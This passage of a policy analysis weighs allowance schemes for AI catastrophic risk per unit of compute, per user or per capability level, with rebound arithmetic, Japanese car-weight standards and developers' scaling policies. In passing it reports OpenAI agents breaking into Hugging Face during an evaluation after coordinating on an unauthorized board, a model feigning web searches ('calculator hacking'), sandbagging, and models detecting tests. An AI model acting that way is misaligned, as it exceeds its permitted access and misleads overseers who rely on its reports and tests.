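−1/x^k − x[a + b(1 − BC/E)]

and its best choice is

x = [k/(a + b(1 − BC/E))]^(1/(k+1))

A company that uses more power per FLOP than its benchmark allows (E above BC) still computes less than it would with no system. One exactly at the benchmark computes the same amount as before. A company that beats the benchmark computes more. The results for k = 1 and a = b = 0.01 are:

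| Case | Net cost per FLOP | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 0.0100 | 10 |
| Fixed allotment | 0.0200 | 7.07 |
| Updating allotment, E = 1.25BC | 0.0120 | 9.13 |
| Updating allotment, E = BC | 0.0100 | 10 |
| Updating allotment, E = 0.75BC | 0.0067 | 12.25 |

At E = 0.5BC the net cost reaches zero, and the model puts no limit on how much the company would compute.

These figures hold the allowance price fixed, which is unrealistic if many companies beat the benchmark and try to sell. In the next example, the price adjusts in a market of two companies with the same k and a as before. The first uses 0.75 units of energy per unit of compute and the second 1.25, and neither can change its ratio. They trade energy allowances with each other, and the price settles where the first company's surplus equals the second's shortfall.

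| Benchmark | First company's compute | Second company's compute | Total compute | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 21.25 |

With the looser benchmark, total compute rises by 2 percent and energy use falls by 3 percent. With the stricter one, compute rises by a quarter and energy use rises by about 6 percent. The same mechanism operates in the fuel standard that Holland and colleagues analyzed, where output of the cleaner fuel grew by more than enough to offset its lower emissions per unit. If the regulator had issued a fixed 17 allowances, energy use could not have exceeded 17.

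The rise in energy use depends on the first company being able to double its computing, and in practice it might lack the chips or the customers. The example also leaves out the improvements in energy efficiency that Bornstein and Bedi hope to encourage, which would lower energy use. Still, the two examples rule out a general proof that the system reduces computing.

Averaging output over two years also weakens the effect. Bornstein and Bedi cite the EU's two-year rolling average, with adjustments of 15 percent, as an example of how to measure output. With such an average, another FLOP this year brings half its allowances next year and half the year after. If the company discounts future income at 10 percent a year, those allowances are worth about 87 percent as much to it as if they came immediately. In the earlier case with E = 0.75BC, the company would choose compute of 10.9 instead of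 12.25, still above the 10 it would choose with no system.

If allocations change only when the average moves by 15 percent, a company just short of that has a reason to use a little more compute, much as cement makers produced clinker to stay above a threshold. The threshold would hardly matter to a company whose compute grows 2.5 times a year, because it would grow by 15 percent in less than two months.

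The algebra is the same if E is risk per FLOP. Developer A's benchmark is twice its risk intensity, so E = 0.5BC. If an allowance costs as much as a unit of compute, A's compute is free.

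## What would an allowance per user, or per capability level, reward?

If a regulator gave out allowances per user instead of per unit of compute, a developer couldn't earn more of them by running pointless calculations. It would have to attract more users, which it already wants to do.

### Harms that come with each conversation

An allowance per user suits harms that occur at a steady rate. If every conversation has about the same small chance of going wrong, bad outcomes grow in proportion to use, as a steel mill's emissions grow with its output.

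OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates of this kind. Each week, about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent have conversations that explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put the totals at about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. At the same rates, a billion weekly users would raise the totals to 700,000 and 1.5 million.

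Many of these people would be unwell even without ChatGPT, so a developer can control only the harm that comes from how the model responds. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of responses that fell short of its guidelines in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. The number of poor responses would therefore exceed its old level only if there were more than 2.86 times as many such conversations (1 ÷ 0.35). A benchmark per user would reward that improvement, and a regulator could check the total number of poor responses.

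A regulator would also have to choose whether to grant allowances per user or per message. OpenAI finds signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 percent of weekly users and 0.03 percent of messages. If allowances were granted per message, a developer would receive the most for people who can't stop talking to the chatbot.

The rates depend on how the developer measures them. Suppose 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis and the detector finds all of them, but also mistakenly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else. The measured rate would be 0.12 percent. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly, and the clinicians it consulted agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable.

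### Forecasting the rate before release

To set an allocation before a model's release, a regulator would need a forecast of the model's failure rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write a new one. They counted the bad answers and later compared the count with the model's behavior after release.

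Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For types of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction right 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better on average than assuming nothing would change.

The largest prediction error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Over 100 million conversations, that means 35,200 cases instead of 1,700. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

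Rare failures are harder to forecast. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 1 million simulated conversations, but it would happen about ten times in 100 million real ones.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. They estimate the probability that a query produces a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than checking once whether it does. They then extrapolate from how this probability rises among the most dangerous queries to queries too rare to appear in the test.

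Their formula is a straight line between the logarithm of the number of queries, n, and −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query in n. In practice, each time n grows tenfold, the number of zeros in "1 in 1,000,000" shrinks by the same proportion. In this made-up example, it shrinks by a third:

| Most dangerous query in | Chance that it produces the harmful answer | Source |
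|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance that it would produce any useful instructions. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, far fewer than the billions that popular chatbots handle.

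The chance of at least one harmful answer among n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces one. If the mix of queries stays the same, doubling the number of queries doubles the expected number of harmful answers. A rate per query is therefore a sensible measure for this kind of risk, but a small test can badly underestimate it. If the trend in the table continues, the average rate is about 1.3 harmful answers per million queries, and more than 90 percent of that comes from queries rarer than one in a thousand, most of which a test of 1,000 queries would miss.

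Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, later estimated the individual probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than by repeatedly asking the original model. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration mathematically.

They also show how much the rate depends on who is asking. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them when asked once and to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 attempts per request. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

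A rate per query thus depends on both the model and the people using it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) test every model on the same artificial set of prompts to remove the differences between users. They caution that the results are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often failures happen in real use, so a regulator could use them to rank models but not to calculate total failures.

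Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt, but someone who finds a query that works can share it, which raises the rate per query even though the model hasn't changed.

### A few dangerous users, or none

Catastrophic misuse would probably come from a handful of people. Another 100 million people asking a model for recipes and homework help doesn't make it more likely that someone uses it to build a biological weapon.

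Suppose a developer has 100 million users and its model poses a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per year. Each allowance covers a one-in-a-million risk, so the developer needs 100. The regulator sets the benchmark at one allowance per million users, so the developer receives exactly 100.

| | At first | Harmless users double | Developer releases a riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 200 million | 200 million |
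| Yearly risk of catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Allowances needed | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Allowances received | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Risk per million users | 1 in a million | 0.5 in a million | 1 in a million |

When the number of harmless users doubles, the developer's risk intensity halves, although nothing has become safer. The developer can sell the 100 spare allowances or use them for a model twice as dangerous. In the last column, its risk intensity is the same as at the start, but the risk to society has doubled.

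The rule would also reward developers for adding inactive users. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected cost of $10 million, and a regulator might expect an allowance to trade at about that price. Each additional user would then earn the developer $10 a year. An account that somebody opens and forgets costs much less than that to maintain, so the developer would profit from giving accounts away or building the chatbot into every phone.

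A regulator could try to count only users who might cause a catastrophe. But a developer that could identify those people should block them.

Some catastrophic risks don't involve any users. A thief could steal a model and run it on a few chips, and a developer could lose control of a model that it uses only internally. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described growing risks from developing and testing models inside the company. It cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agents had broken into the platform in July during a cyber evaluation, according to a METR investigation published in August.

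A benchmark per user would give such a model no allowances before its release, so the developer would have to either buy enough to cover the whole risk or release the model to earn them. This would reward releasing a dangerous model, which a regulator should want to discourage.

### Levels have no units

Catastrophic risk depends much more on what a model can do than on how many people use it. Several developers already sort their models by capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High level, for models that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical level, for models that could introduce new ones.

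These levels are ranks, like first and second place in a race, so dividing risk by them makes no sense. Suppose a High model poses 10 units of risk and a Critical model poses 30. For these same two models, risk per level rises from 10 to 15 if we number the levels 1 and 2, but falls from 10 to 7.5 if we number them 1 and 4.

A continuous score doesn't solve the problem. Ho and colleagues' scale measures how much more capable one model is than another, but adding 10 to every score would keep those differences the same and change every ratio of risk to capability.

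The closest workable rule sets a risk limit for each capability level. When a model reaches a higher level, its limit can loosen, stay the same or tighten.

Suppose a developer upgrades a model from High to Critical capability, which raises its risk from 100 to 150 units unless the developer adds safeguards. The developer receives allowances equal to the limit for the model's level.

| As capability grows, the limit | Allowances at High | Allowances at Critical | After the upgrade |
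|---|---|---|---|
| Loosens | 100 | 180 | 30 to sell |
| Stays the same | 100 | 100 | 50 short |
| Tightens | 100 | 50 | 100 short |

If developers can trade allowances, each unit of risk they avoid is worth the same under all three rules, but the reward for reaching the higher level differs.

**A loosening limit** subsidizes capability. The developer in the example can sell allowances after an upgrade that made its model 50 percent riskier. Someone might still defend this rule by arguing that more capable models bring larger benefits or cost more to make safe.

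**A constant limit** requires safeguards to improve as capability grows. Campos and colleagues take this approach, pairing each capability threshold with a minimum standard for safeguards so that risk stays within a fixed tolerance. If a model would pose 400 units of risk without safeguards and the limit is 100, the safeguards have to remove 75 percent of the risk. At 1,000 units, they have to remove 90 percent. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few ways to reduce the most serious risks, so in practice they often have to hold back capability instead.

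A limit that tightens as models become more capable penalizes capability. This makes sense if more capable models could cause worse catastrophes. When the possible harm doubles, halving the permitted probability of a catastrophe keeps the expected harm the same.

Tightening also rewards developers for staying just below a threshold, as the Swedish power plants did by keeping their output at 48 or 49 gigawatt-hours. A developer could make its model look weaker by testing it less thoroughly. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and OpenAI lists among the risks it is studying.

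### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan has set looser fuel-economy standards for heavier cars since 1979. The required mileage drops in steps, so a car just above a weight threshold can burn noticeably more fuel than one just below it. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined whether manufacturers made cars heavier to get past the thresholds.

They had data on every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, including its weight to the nearest 10 kilograms. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of weights, leaving out the thresholds, and counted how many more models sat at each threshold than the curve predicted. These are some of their results for 2001 to 2008:

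| Weight threshold | Required km per liter, below and above | Models at the threshold, relative to the curve | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 kg | 17.9 and 16.0 | 2.4 times | 104 kg |
| 1,270 kg | 16.0 and 13.0 | 2.5 times | 147 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13.0 and 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 kg |

Manufacturers had made about 10 percent of models heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. When the government introduced new thresholds in 2009, the clusters moved to the new weights, which is good evidence that the rule caused the clustering.

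The 10 percent is a share of models, not of cars sold. The estimate of the added weight may be too low, because Ito and Sallee assumed that no car had moved up more than one step.

The heavier cars used more fuel, which worked against the purpose of the standard. They were also more dangerous to other people on the road. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the extra deaths cost about $1 billion a year, assuming the share of cars sold matches the share of models.

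Standards that loosen with weight do have one advantage. Large cars are harder to make efficient, so a single standard forces their makers into very expensive improvements while makers of small cars do little. In the published version of the study, summarized in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018), the weight-based standard cost less than a single standard without trading, but twice as much as a single standard that let manufacturers trade credits.

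Trading thus deals with differences in cost without rewarding weight. It also weakens the case for a looser risk limit on AI models that are expensive to make safe, because their developers could buy allowances from others under the same limit.

The comparison with cars is limited because a carmaker can add weight cheaply and to within a few kilograms, while greater AI capability takes expensive research. Ito and Sallee's theory implies that the distortion is larger when the regulated attribute is easier to change. A looser limit might therefore affect how developers test models more than what they build, since a developer could get a model just past a threshold by trying harder to bring out its abilities.

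### What developers' own rules do

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires stronger safeguards at higher capability levels. OpenAI won't deploy highly capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out cyber capabilities at Critical, its highest level, in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

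Anthropic started with a similar approach. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy matched safeguards to capability levels to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The risk that Anthropic accepts at a given level can therefore depend on what its rivals do. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Its main sections cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, while the notes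 on safety levels are in an appendix.

It is hard to tell whether these rules amount to a loosening, constant or tightening limit. Safeguards get stricter at higher capability levels, but the remaining risk can still grow if capability grows faster. Campos and colleagues warn that without a defined risk tolerance, which companies' frameworks still lacked in 2025, risk can keep rising while safeguards become less adequate. The limit would then loosen without anyone having decided that it should.

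### Compute, users and capability compared

| | Compute | Users | Capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a regulator measure it? | Fairly well, from chips and data centers | Accounts are easy to count, people less so, and the developer keeps the records | Only through tests and expert judgment |
| Can a developer inflate it? | Yes, with pointless calculations, but they cost money | Yes, cheaply, with free or idle accounts | Real capability is expensive to raise, but test results near a threshold are easier to influence |
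| Does it track catastrophic risk? | Indirectly, and the relationship shifts as algorithms improve | Barely, though it tracks harms that occur in ordinary conversations | Best of the three, but only as a rank |

Capability tests may also become less reliable because models can often detect them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5 percent of those from real conversations. A model that behaves differently during tests could be assigned the wrong capability level.

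Users are a reasonable denominator for harms that a regulator can count, such as bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. For catastrophic risk, capability is the most informative of the three denominators, but it works better as a trigger for safeguards than as a reason to give a developer more allowances. If a regulator sets limits by capability level, they shouldn't loosen as models become more capable.

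## Could total catastrophic risk rise while every developer's risk per unit falls?

It could, for the same reason that the steel mill's total emissions rose while its steel got cleaner. If risk intensity is a developer's hazard per unit of output, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year is

total risk = 1 − exp(−Σ risk intensity × output)

where Σ adds up all developers and exp(−x) is e to the power −x. For small risks the total is almost the plain sum. Two developers with hazards of 0.2 and 0.3 percent a year together pose a risk of 0.499 percent.

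Suppose all developers together impose a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe this year. Each halves its risk per unit every year, while their output grows fivefold a year, roughly as fast as the compute used to train frontier language models.

| Year | Output | Risk per unit | Total risk in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 1/2 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 25 | 1/4 | 0.63% |
| 4 | 125 | 1/8 | 1.56% |

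If both trends continued, the risk in year 7 would be about 22 percent. To hold the total at 0.1 percent, developers would have to cut their risk per unit by 80 percent every year. The starting risk and the halving are hypothetical, since nobody has measured either.

### Growth and rebound

Most of the growth in the table might have happened without any allowances. The rebound is only the part that the allowances cause by subsidizing the expansion of developers that beat the benchmark.

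Suppose output would have grown fourfold a year without the rule, and the subsidy raises this to fivefold.

| Year | No rule, risk per unit constant | Risk per unit halves, no extra output | Risk per unit halves, with extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.63% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 0.8% | 1.56% |

The rebound accounts for 0.76 percentage points of the increase from year 1 to year 4, which is the difference between the last two columns in year 4. The rest comes from growth that would have happened anyway.

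Whether the rule reduced catastrophic risk depends on why risk per unit fell. If developers halved it only because allowances were valuable, the rule cut the year-4 risk from 6.4 to 1.56 percent. If they would have halved it anyway, the rule nearly doubled the year-4 risk, from 0.8 to 1.56 percent.

Total risk can rise this way without developers becoming careless. The subsidy affects how much a developer produces, so even a perfectly conscientious company would respond to it, and its risk per unit could keep falling. If a developer instead relaxed its precautions because it held a permit, its risk per unit would rise, and a regulator tracking intensity might notice.

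### A careful developer and a careless one

Developer A from the earlier example uses 100 units of compute at a risk intensity of 1, and developer B uses 50 units at an intensity of 3.

The regulator now sets a benchmark of 1.5 allowances per unit of compute and lets the developers trade. For each unit of compute, A has half an allowance to spare and B is one and a half short, so the allowances balance only when A uses three times as much compute as B. As with the two products under one standard, total risk depends on which developer adjusts its compute.

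| A's response to a dollar, relative to B's | A's compute | B's compute | Total risk | Total risk if both also cut their intensity by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 50 | 250 | – |
| Equal | 105 | 35 | 210 | 199.5 |
| 9 times | 125 | 41.7 | 250 | 237.5 |
| 20 times | 134.5 | 44.8 | 269 | 255.5 |

In the last column, the regulator also lowers the benchmark by 5 percent. In the bottom row, each developer's risk per unit has fallen by 5 percent, but total risk has risen by 2 percent.

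Each unit of compute that B gives up removes 3 units of risk, so total risk rises only if A adds more than 3 units of compute for each one B gives up. This seems unlikely while chips are scarce. It would be more likely if B barely reacted to the cost of allowances, for example because a government or patient investors covered it, or if the two developers were closer in safety. With intensities of 1 and 1.25, total risk would rise if A added more than 1.25 units of compute for each one B gave up.

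### Where the comparison with carbon fails

A regulator has to estimate risk instead of metering it, so the same mistake can affect every unit. Suppose a developer's risk intensity is really 1.5 and assessors put it at 1. They miss 50 units of risk at 100 units of compute, and 250 at 500. Output-based allocation lets this hidden risk grow with output, whereas a fixed allocation of 100 allowances would limit the developer to 100 units of estimated risk, and therefore to 50 units of hidden risk.

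The estimates could be wrong by much more than half. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists several published probabilities. The AI Futures Project's example uses 75 percent for a full-speed transition to AI that outperforms top experts. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. As accumulated hazards, these range 27-fold, from 0.05 to 1.39, though they cover different events and periods.

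Asking more experts doesn't remove the problem. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The panel put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years at 21.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4). Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarize what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies. If the experts all shared the same error, the interval would be just as narrow.

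The formula also assumes that units fail independently, but copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year.

| | Copies fail independently | All copies share one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one copy fails | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that 100 or more fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

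A flaw shared across copies is less dangerous than the formula implies if one failure is enough for a catastrophe. But if a catastrophe requires many copies to fail at once, a shared flaw is the only real danger, and testing copies one at a time would miss it.

Copies can also act together. METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part in the attack, after agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board. If opportunities for coordination grow with the number of pairs of agents, risk grows with the square of output.

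Suppose a developer's risk is q + 0.01q², where q is the number of agents in thousands. With 100,000 agents the risk is 200 units, or 2 per thousand agents. With 200,000 it is 600 units, or 3 per thousand. Doubling the number of agents triples the risk. A benchmark based on the smaller deployment would therefore be too generous for the larger one.

Risk could also grow more slowly than output. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic study of how transformative AI might cause extinction, includes a scenario where the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. If AI risk followed compute in this way and each fivefold increase added 0.1 percentage points, a year of fivefold growth would raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Risk per unit of compute would fall by 60 percent without any safety work.

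A catastrophe also can't be offset. A mill that emits too much one year can make up for it by emitting less the next, or by paying someone to remove the carbon. A developer that takes too much risk can take less later, but this keeps the total within a long-run budget only if no catastrophe happens in the meantime.

A regulator also would not easily notice that total risk had exceeded its limit. Suppose it at first thinks a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and one of 1 percent are equally likely. After ten years without a catastrophe, it should still give the higher figure a 48 percent chance.

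### When a careful developer's growth lowers the total

The case for subsidizing output is stronger if careful developers take business from careless ones. Governments subsidize steel production through allowances partly because foreign mills might otherwise make the steel with more emissions. An AI developer with good safeguards could likewise argue that if it produced less, a riskier rival would produce more.

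Suppose a careful developer with risk intensity r adds one unit of output, and rivals with intensity R lose d units as a result. Total risk changes by r − dR, so it falls when

d > r ÷ R

If the careful developer's intensity is 1 and its rivals' is 3, its growth lowers total risk if each new unit displaces more than a third of a rival's unit. If the rivals' intensity is 1.25, each new unit must displace more than 0.8 of a rival's unit. The table shows how total risk changes when the careful developer adds 100 units.

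| Effect on rivals' output | Rivals' intensity is 3 | Rivals' intensity is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 20 units | +160 | +125 |
| No change | +100 | +100 |
| Falls by 20 | +40 | +75 |
| Falls by 50 | −50 | +37.5 |
| Falls by 90 | −170 | −12.5 |

Displacement could be high in the short run, because the supply of chips is limited and one developer's purchases leave fewer for others. But the buyer who misses out might be a weather service rather than a careless AI lab. And in a market that grows several-fold a year, much of the careful developer's new output will add to the total rather than displace other developers' output.

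A careful developer can also supply defenses. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that AI was uncovering flaws on a similar scale across the industry. If such work cut B's risk intensity by a fifth, from 3 to 2.4, B's 50 units would impose 30 fewer units of risk, and A's 100 additional units would need to displace only 29 of B's, down from 33. But attackers can search for the same flaws, so the benefit depends on defenders fixing them first.

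*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) provides the best quantitative support. It models a leading country and a follower that both develop frontier AI. When the leader accepts a risk ceiling, the chance of a catastrophe at its own frontier falls from 75 to 65 percent, ignoring the follower. But if the follower keeps racing, the global probability rises from 80 to 97 percent in one version of the model. The follower's contribution rises from 13 to 47 percentage points, which more than offsets the reduction from the leader's restraint.

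The model also includes a case in which the leader lowers global risk by doing more capability research:

| Leading country's share of compute for capability research | Global catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| 0.85%, the least that keeps its lead | 72% |
| 2.5% | 57% |
| 5%, with 25% for safety research | 41% |

These are scenario results, and the last row combines more capability research with much more safety research. But the results show that the displacement argument can be right by a wide margin.

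Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also supports the table's first row, where rivals speed up. In its model, three labs competing for commercial leadership complete the transition in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. If the full-speed risk is 75 percent, removing the contest closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Each lab races harder when there are more labs. A subsidy that rewards every lab for growing adds to what each gains by speeding up.

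Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, but raises the risk of doom on one side of a critical market size and lowers it on the other. A regulator would need to know which side the industry was on to tell whether a subsidy would help.

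### Anthropic's reasons for not pausing alone

The displacement argument is the main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic explains in the current version that total risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

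Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The condition for displacement also applies to a pause. Suppose a developer with an intensity of 1 stops producing 100 units, and 80 of them move to rivals. If the rivals' intensity is 3, total risk rises by 140 units. If it is 1, total risk falls by 20. So the argument that a pause would raise total risk holds only if customers move and the rivals are considerably less safe. Anthropic gives no number for either in its stated reasons. Losing the developer's safety research would add to the risk.

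The argument also leads to a bad result when every developer uses it. Suppose five developers each impose a risk of 1 percentage point a year. Each can correctly say that 80 percent of the risk comes from the others and would remain if it stopped. If all five continue for this reason, society faces a risk of about 4.9 percent a year, which they could have avoided by stopping together.

Anthropic has partly anticipated this. If it relies on "marginal risk analysis", which compares its own risk with the risk that other developers' systems unavoidably pose, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also report what it did to encourage regulation, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until there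 is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.

In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund raise the possibility that displacement works in the other direction. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and some may now weaken theirs. A pause might also have been a credible warning that moved governments to act. Williams and Freund still came to see Anthropic's policy change more positively. The old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them, and gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold.

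Pausing can make commercial sense for whichever developer is ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a strategy for two competing firms in which the one behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what is currently safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

In November 2026, without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that the delays were costly (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He said he might extend the delay if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

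Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading American developers are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Six weeks could therefore use up much of a lead over an American rival but only a small part of one over a Chinese rival. The amount of business that moved to competitors would be useful evidence about d, but it is too early to know it.

### What growth models conclude

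Economists have asked a broader version of the same question: does a richer, more technologically advanced society face more existential risk? The hazard in Aschenbrenner (2019), *Existential Risk and Growth*, rises with output and falls with spending on safety:

hazard = constant × C^ε ÷ H^β

C is the production of consumption goods, H is the production of safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the hazard. If ε is 1 and β is 0.5, doubling C and H raises the hazard by 41 percent. A society that spent a constant share of its output on safety would therefore become less safe as it grew.

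Aschenbrenner finds that risk can nevertheless rise and then fall. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they shift spending towards safety.

In a later paper with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster growth usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. If the danger comes from living with a particular level of technology, faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year during a dangerous stretch of development and zero afterwards. The total risk is 39 percent if the stretch takes 50 years and 22 percent if it takes 25.

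The result can change if the danger comes from making each advance. If each new technology carries its own risk of disaster, developing it sooner doesn't change the total risk. If making many advances at once is more dangerous, speed raises the total. For example, if the hazard at any moment is proportional to the pace raised to the power 1.5, doubling the pace raises the accumulated hazard over the same set of advances by 41 percent. In the newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

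This is a serious argument against treating output growth as bad in itself, but it doesn't transfer easily to allowances for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their simplest result holds only if every technology that affects risk speeds up equally. In one of their examples, the dangerous technology grows with time while a separate safety factor improves on a fixed schedule. Speeding up only the dangerous technology reduces the chance of long-run survival from positive to zero. An allowance per unit of compute would mostly speed up AI, and it is uncertain whether it would also speed up defenses.

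The conclusions also depend on a hazard formula that *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a vast simplification. The critique suggests that the work should move an undecided reader only a little towards its conclusions.

Gan's models apply the same approach to AI. In Gan's scenario for risk ceilings, safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. Over the 18-month transition, this makes a model of any given capability 79 percent less dangerous. But capability grows so much that the hazard still rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. A regulator who tracked only the hazard at each level of capability would see it fall steadily.

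More safety spending greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe in these models. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a developer moves compute from customers to safety research without delaying any capability. When customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the transition, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the probability falls to 14 percent.

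In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk a society should accept in exchange for growth. In his model, which has no safety spending, using AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, δ. Society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10 percent divided by δ. A year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption in the United States today, and its value rises as people get richer.

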